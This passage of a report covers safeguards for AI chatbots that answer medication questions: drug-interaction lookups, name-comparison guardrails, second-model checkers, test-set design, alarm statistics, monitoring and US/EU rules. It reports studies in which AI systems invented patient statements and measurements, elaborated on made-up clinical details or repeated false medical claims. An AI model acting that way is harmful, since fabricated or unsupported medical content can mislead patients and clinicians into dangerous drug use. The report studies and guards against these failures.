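| 5. Compare the answer with the record | Fixed rules for names, numbers, severity and action, plus a model for meaning | A reassuring phrase passes the rules |
| 6. Block, correct or escalate | Fixed rule | Nobody is available to take the case |

The lookup in the third step should run whether or not the patient asks about interactions. The woman with the new antibiotic had a dangerous combination of drugs but asked only how to take the antibiotic.

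Fixed rules suit the lookup and the final decision because they give the same result every time, while a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question or from one run to the next. A team can also test the rules on every pair in the database before release, and find and correct any rule that fails.

Giving the model the right record reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, used each drug's code to find its package insert and put the relevant passages into the prompt. With this lookup, the share of prescriptions for which Qwen3-14B contradicted the insert or established guidance fell from 19.7% to 4.7% (10 of 213). The fifth step is necessary because of these remaining errors.

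*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a filter that rejects any number in the generated text that does not appear in the input. The model can still misuse a number that does appear there. If the record gives a methotrexate dose of "7.5 mg once a week", the filter would accept "7.5 mg daily" because 7.5 is in the record. To catch this error, the filter has to check the amount, unit and frequency as one item.

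*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes MEDIC, an online-pharmacy system for prescription directions. A model extracts up to nine components of a direction, and fixed rules compare them with the pharmacy's medication catalog. If the model extracts "apply" for a tablet but the catalog lists "take", MEDIC stops and makes no suggestion.

For a severe interaction, it is probably safest for the software to insert a complete stored warning that pharmacists have approved, instead of having the model write one. The rules then need to check only the text around the warning. If that text describes the combination as safe, the software should block it and show the stored warning alone. If an answer lacks a severe warning, as in "it may interact with warfarin", the software can add the warning at the top. If the database has no entry, the case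 should go to a pharmacist.

A model can help detect contradictions that a list of phrases would miss, such as "there's no need to worry about this pair". It should be allowed to add a block but not to remove one. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends sending alerts to a clinician and never changing medicines automatically. A patient at home should see the warning while waiting for the clinician, because the next dose may be due before the clinician responds.

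### Three guardrails in drug-safety reports

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed account of such checks. *Scientific Reports* published the work in July 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*. The drug company GSK funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

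The model, mT5-XL, translated Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English for drug-safety staff. Experts judged only 73 of 210 translations (35%) clinically accurate, and 127 (60%) contained a wrong drug name or wrong information about a drug.

The first guardrail screens incoming documents. It turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measures the distance to the most similar reports in the training data. A document far from all of them is probably not a side-effect report, so the software can discard it or send it to a person.

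Hakim and colleagues tested this screen on 80 real reports and 25 unsuitable documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. Distance separated the two groups fairly well (AUROC 0.80). The test didn't cover a normal stream of incoming documents. It also couldn't show whether the screen would reject a genuine report of a new and unusual side effect, the kind drug-safety staff most need to see.

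The second guardrail compares names. Software searches the Japanese source and the English output for terms from a drug dictionary and a dictionary of side effects, and matches brand names with generic ones. It then lists every term that appears in only one of the two texts:

mismatches = (source terms − output terms) + (output terms − source terms)

If the source mentions warfarin and paracetamol but the output mentions warfarin and ibuprofen, the output has dropped one drug and added another. Either change is enough to stop the report and send it for correction. The researchers call this a hard guardrail because it gives a yes-or-no result, whereas the other two give a score.

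In 20 randomly chosen cases, the check caught every drug name that the model had invented. This is encouraging, but it is too little evidence for the abstract's claim that the guardrails succeeded in "eliminating the occurrence of key errors". Even if each case had contained one invented name, catching all 20 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The test also didn't cover other errors that could harm patients, such as a wrong dose next to the right drug.

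The check worked less well for side effects. Many terms had no match even in the human translations, perhaps because people often describe side effects in everyday words. In routine use, those false mismatches could cause alert fatigue among the staff who review them.

The third guardrail highlights doubtful words. For each token, the software computes the entropy (spread) of the model's probabilities. It then colors the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy, using darker shades for the top 5% and 1%.

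Translations that experts judged clinically accurate had higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, so a reviewer who started with the reports scored as most uncertain would have started with the better ones. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may be most confident where it is most likely to be wrong, but they still call the scores a useful signal, which seems too generous. They compared only whole-report averages and showed a single highlighted example, so it is unknown whether the highlighted words were the mistranslated ones.

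None of the three tests measured whether the guardrails helped staff correct reports, and the task was to translate text rather than give advice. The name check is the easiest to transfer to a chatbot, because a patient's question and the system's answer should also mention the same drugs.

### Following one wrong name through the checks

Suppose a man who takes warfarin has a tooth infection, and his dentist prescribes the antibiotic metronidazole. Metronidazole raises the INR and can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin. Its name resembles that of metformin, a diabetes drug that has no severe interaction with warfarin. The man asks a chatbot whether he can take his new tablets, and it tells him metformin is fine with warfarin.

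Which check catches the mistake depends on where the name changed:

| What happened | Checks that let it through | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The man typed "metronidazole", but the model read it as "metformin" | Dictionary and database lookup | Comparing the names in the question and the answer |
| He dictated "metronidazole", but the dictation software wrote "metformin" | Dictionary, database lookup and name comparison | Asking what the tablets are for, or reading the pharmacy record |
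| He typed "metronidozole", and the software recognized only warfarin | Name comparison, if it skips unknown words | A rule that stops at any unrecognized drug name |

In the dictation case, every check that relies on the typed text passes, because the question, the lookup and the answer all refer to the wrong drug. Only information from outside the text can reveal the error. If the system asks, "Is this metformin, for diabetes?", the man will probably say it is for his tooth. A designer can require this kind of question whenever a drug's name is easily confused with that of another drug that would be dangerous for the patient.

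Hakim and colleagues' check does not match misspelled drug names, so it can miss them. If the output contained both "metronidazole" and "metronidozole", the correct spelling would match the source and the misspelling would go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues' system handles failed matches more safely by flagging the prescription for manual review when it can't match a drug to its knowledge base. But all the drugs in their test were in the knowledge base, so the study did not test this safeguard.

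### When the database or the patient's record has a gap

A lookup for a drug pair can return an interaction, an entry stating that reviewers found none, or no entry. The system can report to a patient that no interaction is known only if reviewers checked the pair and found none. If there is no entry, it should report that it has no information about the pair and refer the question to a pharmacist.

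Models can easily blur this distinction. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of drug-induced liver injury, warns that an answer may treat missing evidence as reassuring, and that retrieving documents does not settle whether a model should answer. A developer can avoid this by having the software, rather than the model, write the sentence about a missing entry, as with the stored warning.

Gaps are common because the major drug-interaction databases share few of their interacting pairs. New drugs, herbal products and foods need particular care. An entry may also be wrong if nobody with clinical training has checked it. Blotske and colleagues found that DDI-Corpus, a large research dataset, listed warfarin and Coumadin as having no relation, although Coumadin is a brand of warfarin. A system that relied on this dataset could miss a patient taking a double dose.

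The patient's record can have gaps too, or contain important facts only in free-text notes. HELIOT, a decision-support system by De Vito and colleagues, uses a language model to search those notes for past drug reactions. A conventional program might interrupt the doctor whenever a patient with a recorded penicillin reaction gets a related antibiotic. HELIOT also looks for a note that the patient has since taken that antibiotic without trouble.

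HELIOT looks up a drug's ingredients, contraindications and side effects in a database built from Italian drug leaflets while searching the patient's notes for problem ingredients. The model then classifies the reaction and its severity, and explains its reasoning. In 1,000 synthetic cases, it sorted patients into seven classes with an F1 score of 0.987. It gave an interrupting alert in 45.5% of cases, a quieter alert in 14.9% and none in 39.6%.

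De Vito and colleagues estimate that this would cut interrupting alerts by 50.2% compared with traditional systems, which implies that those systems would have interrupted in about 91% of the cases. The reduction could be much smaller in a real hospital. Real notes contain abbreviations, contradictions and poorly recorded reactions, and no doctor used HELIOT in the test. Wrongly suppressing an alert is also more dangerous than showing an unnecessary one, so the system needs testing on real notes before it suppresses any alerts.

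### A one-sentence caution in the prompt

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest safeguard to add. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave the descriptions to six models and recorded whether each model elaborated on the invented detail. In one condition, they added a line which, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, warned that the information might be inaccurate.

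The caution reduced the average rate of elaboration from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Making the output less random did not significantly reduce the rate. In the press release, one of the researchers says the caution cut errors "nearly in half", but the average fell by only a third.

This is a large gain for one sentence, but GPT-4o still elaborated on almost a quarter of the invented details. A fixed rule can prevent specific errors entirely, whereas a prompt only makes them less likely. For invented diseases, software could search a medical dictionary and ask the user about any term it can't find. It would also flag misspellings and very new terms, but asking about these takes little effort.

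Neither safeguard helps with a false claim about a real drug, because every term in the claim is in the dictionary. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (February 2026) describes a later study of nine models and more than a million prompts, in which the models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. A false sentence in a patient's notes can therefore enter the answer even if the interaction database is correct.

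### When a second model does the checking

Some developers use a second language model to check the first one's answer. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports a test of this in simulated consultations with OpenManus, a system in which a model carries out several steps on its own. In one set of cases, OpenManus invented 728 patient statements and measurements, and a Llama 4 model blocked 532 of them (73%). The 196 it missed affected the diagnosis in 70% of the cases.

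These inventions should have been fairly easy to detect, since the checker could compare each one with what the patient had said. An error that both models share, such as the one about spacing simvastatin and clarithromycin, is harder to catch. The developer should therefore give the checker the database record and ask whether the answer contradicts it, rather than whether the answer is correct. The checker then compares two texts and needs to recall much less.

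Training a model as a checker also seems to help. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognize unsafe prescriptions, including drug interactions, drugs that are risky in pregnancy and drugs that older people should avoid. In November 2026, models trained as checkers caught most hazards, while Qwen models without this training largely failed. MedGemma, which has medical training, did better than those Qwen models. Interactions between drugs and food remained a weak point.

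The correct answers in *MedGuardBench* come from fixed clinical rules. When the drugs and patient details are in structured form, running those rules directly would be more reliable than training a model to imitate them. A trained checker is more useful when these details appear only in conversation or free-text notes.

### Warnings lost when the text gets shorter

A correct answer can pass the checks and still become dangerous if another program shortens it. A phone may show only the first line, a voice assistant may read only two sentences aloud, and a hospital system may add a summary to the patient's record. If the answer about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole starts with "Take each tablet with a full glass of water", a preview may show that instruction without any warning.

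The software should therefore run the comparison on the text that the user will actually see. Hakim and colleagues' name check would notice if "warfarin" disappeared from a summary, but not if only "life-threatening bleeding" did. A safer approach is to treat the warning as one unit that other programs can't edit. Pharmacists can also approve a short version for small screens:

> "Don't start Bactrim yet. With warfarin it can cause life-threatening bleeding. Call your pharmacist today."

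If even this doesn't fit, the preview should say only "Important warning about your new medicine: open before taking it". The same rule should apply to translations, since a translated warning can have the right drug names but the wrong instruction.

### Adding a pharmacist

All these checks send some cases to a person, so their value depends partly on how well people work with the model. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested this with six pharmacists in Singapore. The team hid 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases from 16 specialties. The pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of five models.

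| Errors identified | Pharmacists alone | Pharmacists with the model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46% | 61% |
| Wrong dose, frequency or duration | 52% | 43% |

Pharmacists using the model also found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, compared with 52% for the model alone and about 44% for pharmacists alone. But the overall differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the gain could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing a significant improvement.

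The decline in performance on dosing errors is equally uncertain, but automation bias could explain it. Pharmacists may have looked less carefully at doses that the model had not flagged. An automatic check against fixed dose limits would suit this type of error, at least for drugs with clear limits for age, weight and kidney function.

Ong and colleagues also gave the models drug monographs and hospital guidelines. This improved the accuracy of four of the five models but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 51% without the documents and 49% with them. The system retrieved up to 50 passages similar to the question, so irrelevant or conflicting text may have interfered with the model's answers. Liu and colleagues' exact lookup avoids some of this text, though the two studies differ too much to compare fairly.

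Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from combining people and software. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 real outpatient prescriptions, of which 62 were inappropriate. Alone, the pharmacists caught 34. The model alone caught all 62 but wrongly flagged 15 appropriate prescriptions. With the model's help, the pharmacists caught 61 and wrongly flagged only five, so they dismissed most of its false alarms.

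The pharmacists also worked faster with the model, taking 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33. However, the prescriptions contained a median of only two drugs, and none had a clinically significant interaction. The study supports using the design to find wrong indications, wrong doses and duplicate drugs, but provides no evidence on whether it catches severe interactions, where a missed warning could be fatal.

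## Testing the safeguards before release and watching them in use

Each safeguard can pass its own test and the product can still fail. The lookup may find a severe interaction, for example, but the app may then cut the warning off the end of the answer. A team therefore has to test the finished product, using the text that appears on the user's screen. Four results matter most:

| Result | What to count | How a bad system could still do well on it |
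|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | Severe cases in which the user saw no clear warning | Warn about everything |
| False alarms | Harmless cases in which the user saw a severe warning | Never warn |
| Information withheld | Answers that left out something the user needed | Answer every question, including those it should hand over |
| Changed behavior | Users who held off taking the drug or called a pharmacist, compared with users who saw no warning | Frighten people away from drugs they need |

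### Why a single accuracy figure hides the failures

Suppose users ask 10,000 medication questions, of which 100 involve a severe interaction. A system that never warns anyone makes the right decision on 9,900 questions, so it is 99% accurate even though it misses all 100 severe interactions.

Another system has a sensitivity of 95% (it warns in 95% of the severe cases) and a specificity of 95% (it gives no warning in 95% of the others):

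| | Severe interaction | No severe interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No warning | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

This system is 95% accurate, so it would rank below the one that never warns. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

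In this example, 1% of questions involve a severe interaction (the prevalence). Raising the sensitivity to 99% barely changes the share of warnings that are correct, which is then 17%. That leaves about five false alarms for every real one, so alert fatigue is likely. Raising the specificity to 99% instead increases the share to 49%, because almost all the questions are harmless and each extra percentage point of specificity removes 99 false alarms per 10,000 questions.

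The share of alarms that are real depends just as much on the mix of test questions. If half the questions involved a severe interaction, 95% of the same system's alarms would be real. A team that tests on such a mix should recalculate this share for the questions it expects from users.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how people respond to a warning. In the Philadelphia trial, the warfarin alert succeeded 57.2% of the time. If users of this system responded as often, its 95 correct warnings would prevent about 54 of the 100 dangerous combinations. If one in ten of the 495 people who got a false alarm skipped a drug they needed, about 50 people would go untreated. Measuring the actual effects requires a comparison with users who see no warning.

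A reply can contain an accurate warning and still leave out something the patient needs. For example, it can warn correctly about warfarin but fail to mention that the patient's infection needs treatment. Reviewers therefore have to check each reply against a list of what that patient needed.

### How many severe cases are enough

A test with no misses does not show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

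(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 severe cases without a miss. Among a million questions with the same mix as above, 10,000 would involve a severe interaction, and the system could miss 100 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 severe cases without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

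The test cases have to be independent. Thirty drug pairs in ten wordings each make 300 questions, but a system that doesn't recognize one of the pairs will probably fail all ten of its wordings. The peer reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study raised a similar objection to the study's 16 variants per case. Adding wordings helps a team learn how the system copes with different phrasing, but the team needs more drug pairs to learn about the miss rate across pairs.

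### Building the test set

Real users rarely type two generic drug names correctly in one sentence. These invented questions all concern the warfarin combination:

| Variation | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Can I have the sulfa pills for my bladder with my blood thinner?" | Whether the system asks which drugs these are |
| Brand names | "I'm on Jantoven and just got Septra." | The drug dictionary |
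| Misspelling | "is bactrum ok with warfrin" | Whether an unrecognized name stops the answer |
| Long conversation | The user mentions warfarin in the first message and Bactrim 40 messages later | Whether the software keeps a list of the user's drugs |
| Another language | "Tomo Sintrom y me han recetado Septrin." | Local drugs and brands |
| Harmless twin | "I stopped warfarin last year. How do I take Bactrim?" | False alarms |

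The Spanish example uses Sintrom (acenocoumarol), a relative of warfarin that is more common in Spain. A test set translated from English would miss it, so fluent speakers who know local prescribing should write the questions for each language.

The team should report each variation separately, because a good average can hide a poor result for misspellings. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which 94% of previously correct medical answers failed tests that kept changing the questions. Those tests searched for failures, so ordinary users would cause far fewer, but a correct answer to one wording is still weak evidence that the next wording will also get one. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites Rajkomar and colleagues (2026), who found that questions about suicide and self-harm made up less than 0.7% of the benchmarks they examined, so a team that borrows a public benchmark may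 have to write most of its dangerous cases itself.

A test result applies only to the version tested. The company behind the model may change the model, and the developer may change the prompt or the drug database. The team should rerun the whole test set after any such change and compare the results case by case. Even if the old and new versions each miss three cases out of 300, the new version may have missed three dangers that the old one caught.

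The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released a discussion paper in August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in another company's model, and gave contracts and technical controls as examples, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

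The last step before release can be a shadow deployment, in which the system processes real questions but nobody acts on its output. Clinicians compare its answers with what they would have advised. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists this among the methods the FDA is considering, along with tests on past patient data, conversations with actors playing patients, and prospective studies. A shadow deployment gives realistic rates of misses and false alarms, but it can't show how users respond to warnings because they never see them.

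### Language models as graders of harm

Physicians cannot read thousands of test answers after every update, so developers often have a language model grade them. *No-Harm-Jury*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows how much these graders can disagree.

In April 2026 a small open model, Ministral-14B, answered 3,000 questions from three medical benchmarks. Five models, including Ministral, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. The researchers took the median of the five scores for each kind and classified an answer as "critical" if any median reached 0.4. Critical answers made up 13.4% of the total for MedQA (US licensing-exam questions), 9.0% for MedMCQA (Indian entrance-exam questions) and 2.9% for PubMedQA.

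The graders differed greatly in strictness. Gemma 3 gave an average score of 0.158, more than twice Ministral's 0.072. Qwen2.5-Coder's scores for factual and other informational harm averaged 40% of the panel's mean. The graders also disagreed about which answers were worse, with correlations between pairs of graders ranging from 0.23 to 0.53. Ministral was the most lenient grader overall, which may reflect a bias toward its own answers.

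*No-Harm-Jury* compares this with a 2026 study by Nasser, who found almost no agreement between language models' absolute scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.042. Yet each model was consistent with itself. A grader's scores can therefore seem reliable when it is run twice, even though another model would have scored the same answers quite differently.

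Taking the median limits the influence of one odd grader, but it doesn't help when most graders make the same mistake. In the researchers' example of a critical answer, four of the five graders gave a score of at least 0.5 for informational harm. Their main complaint was that the answer did not discuss alternative diagnoses, and the researchers concede that the critical rating may be a false positive. The cutoff can also class acceptable answers as critical, because the researchers told graders that scores from 0.2 to 0.5 meant "acceptable" but counted an answer as critical at a median of 0.4.

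No physician labeled any of the answers, so 13.4% is the rate at which the panel raised flags, and the rate of harmful answers is unknown. If a team knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 13.4% of answers are flagged, a hypothetical sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% imply that 9.9% of all answers are harmful. With the same sensitivity but a specificity of 88%, the estimate falls to 1.8%.

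The study also excluded 151 empty answers, 98 of them on MedQA. That is reasonable in a study of harmful text, but a product test would count each empty answer as information withheld. On MedQA, empty answers alone would produce a failure rate of almost 10%.

Automated grading worked much better in NOHARM, where the grader only had to match each answer to actions that physicians had already rated. But the two *IatroBench* graders disagreed about most of the omissions, which shows that a grader's instructions matter too. A team should give its grader narrow questions, such as "Does the answer mention bleeding?" or "Does it tell the patient not to start the antibiotic yet?" Physicians should review every severe case that the system fails, plus a random sample of the rest, including answers that the grader passed. The team can then use the physicians' labels to calculate the grader's sensitivity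 and specificity for the formula.

### Watching the system in use

After release, the easiest data to collect are the reasons clinicians give for overriding warnings. These can reveal a faulty rule, such as the one behind almost half the "very severe" alerts at the teaching hospital described earlier. But clinicians can override only the warnings they see, so their reasons don't reveal dangers the system missed.

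To find those, reviewers have to read answers that carried no warning. In the example of 10,000 questions, a random sample of 500 from the 9,410 unflagged answers has only a 24% chance of including even one of the five misses. If all five are among 1,000 unflagged answers that concern users who take two or more drugs, a random sample of 500 from that group has about a 97% chance of including at least one. The team should still read some answers from outside the group, since the system may have failed to recognize a user's second drug.

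Incident reports can reveal actual injuries, but they undercount them, as the French figures probably do. The product should have a button for reporting a harmful answer, and the developer should store the full conversation and record which versions of the model, prompt and database produced it. Without these records, investigators may be in the same position as the doctors in the bromide case, who could not find out what ChatGPT had written.

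Published results from live systems are rare, but MEDIC, the system for prescription directions, reduced near misses by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) during an experimental deployment at an online pharmacy. Near misses are errors caught before they reach the patient. They are far more common than injuries, so a team can detect a change sooner. However, staff can count only the errors they notice, so automation bias could lower the count without making anyone safer.

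The team should decide before release what would make it withdraw the system, because it will later be under pressure to explain away bad results. Suppose it expects its monthly audit to find one missed severe interaction on average. If nothing has changed, the chance of finding four or more in a month is about 1.9%, so a trigger set at four would cause a false alarm about once every four years. A death or serious injury that the system may have caused should trigger an immediate review, whatever the count.

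The team should also set a trigger for withdrawal if the safeguards themselves cause harm, since the Philadelphia trial ended because of delayed treatment. To keep some protection after withdrawal, the team can turn off the generated answers and leave the database lookup, the stored warnings and the pharmacist's phone number in place.

It is less clear who has to do this work. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products continue to perform well, but that "that's not always happening". In its discussion paper, the FDA considers accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has in practice been reluctant to do this for other devices. The approach would be a poor choice for fatal drug interactions, because monitoring can detect a missed interaction only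 after a patient has received the answer.

### What the US rules require

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance itself is not binding. Software must meet all four of the law's criteria to be excluded:

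| Criterion | Interaction warning for a doctor | The same warning for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing | Meets it | Meets it |
| Uses medical information, such as drug labeling and the patient's record | Meets it | Meets it |
| Supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Meets it | Fails: the user is not a professional |
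| Lets the professional review the basis for the advice independently | Meets it if the basis is clear and the decision isn't urgent | Fails for the same reason |

The guidance lists drug interaction notifications for professionals among its examples of software that can be excluded. It recommends that the software link directly to a trusted, current source and disclose any missing patient data. A structured warning can do both in its source and patient-factor fields.

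Software that gives a professional one specific instruction fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A hard stop is more difficult to classify, because blocking an order arguably directs the doctor's decision.

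In the FDA staff presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) classify software for urgent uses as a device, including software that detects stroke or sepsis and alerts a professional. The reason is that the agency expects automation bias to increase when there is no time to consider other information. However, the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had 75 minutes for six cases and still did worse with faulty advice, so being able to review the basis for a recommendation evidently doesn't ensure that a doctor will do so.

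Under the guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, although other FDA policies exempt some low-risk products from enforcement. Yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's oversight. This is largely because the legal definition depends on a product's intended use. A company that offers a chatbot for general purposes, under terms that rule out diagnosis and treatment, can argue that it isn't selling a device. Those terms, which did nothing to help the man who took bromide, may therefore matter a good deal to the company's legal position.

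The FDA's discussion paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, Covington notes. It proposes ranking risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper received hundreds of comments, but formal guidance could take months or years. The agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and MedTech Dive reports that none uses generative AI.

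### What the EU rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical AI product can fall into this category because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale, or because it has a use that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, keep logs, state its accuracy in the instructions, allow human oversight and monitor it after sale. The Act names automation bias and requires a design that helps the people overseeing the system stay aware of it. These duties cover much of the testing and monitoring described above, but they don't set a maximum rate of missed interactions.

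Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until then, makers of medical devices must still follow the EU's existing device law, which has its own requirements for clinical evidence and incident reports.

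A general chatbot is usually outside the high-risk category, because its maker does not offer it for a medical purpose or a listed use. Its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but such a notice is only a disclaimer. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, such as documenting it. If a company advertises its chatbot for checking drug combinations, however, US and European regulators can treat the advertising as evidence of a medical purpose, even if the company denies one in its terms of use.
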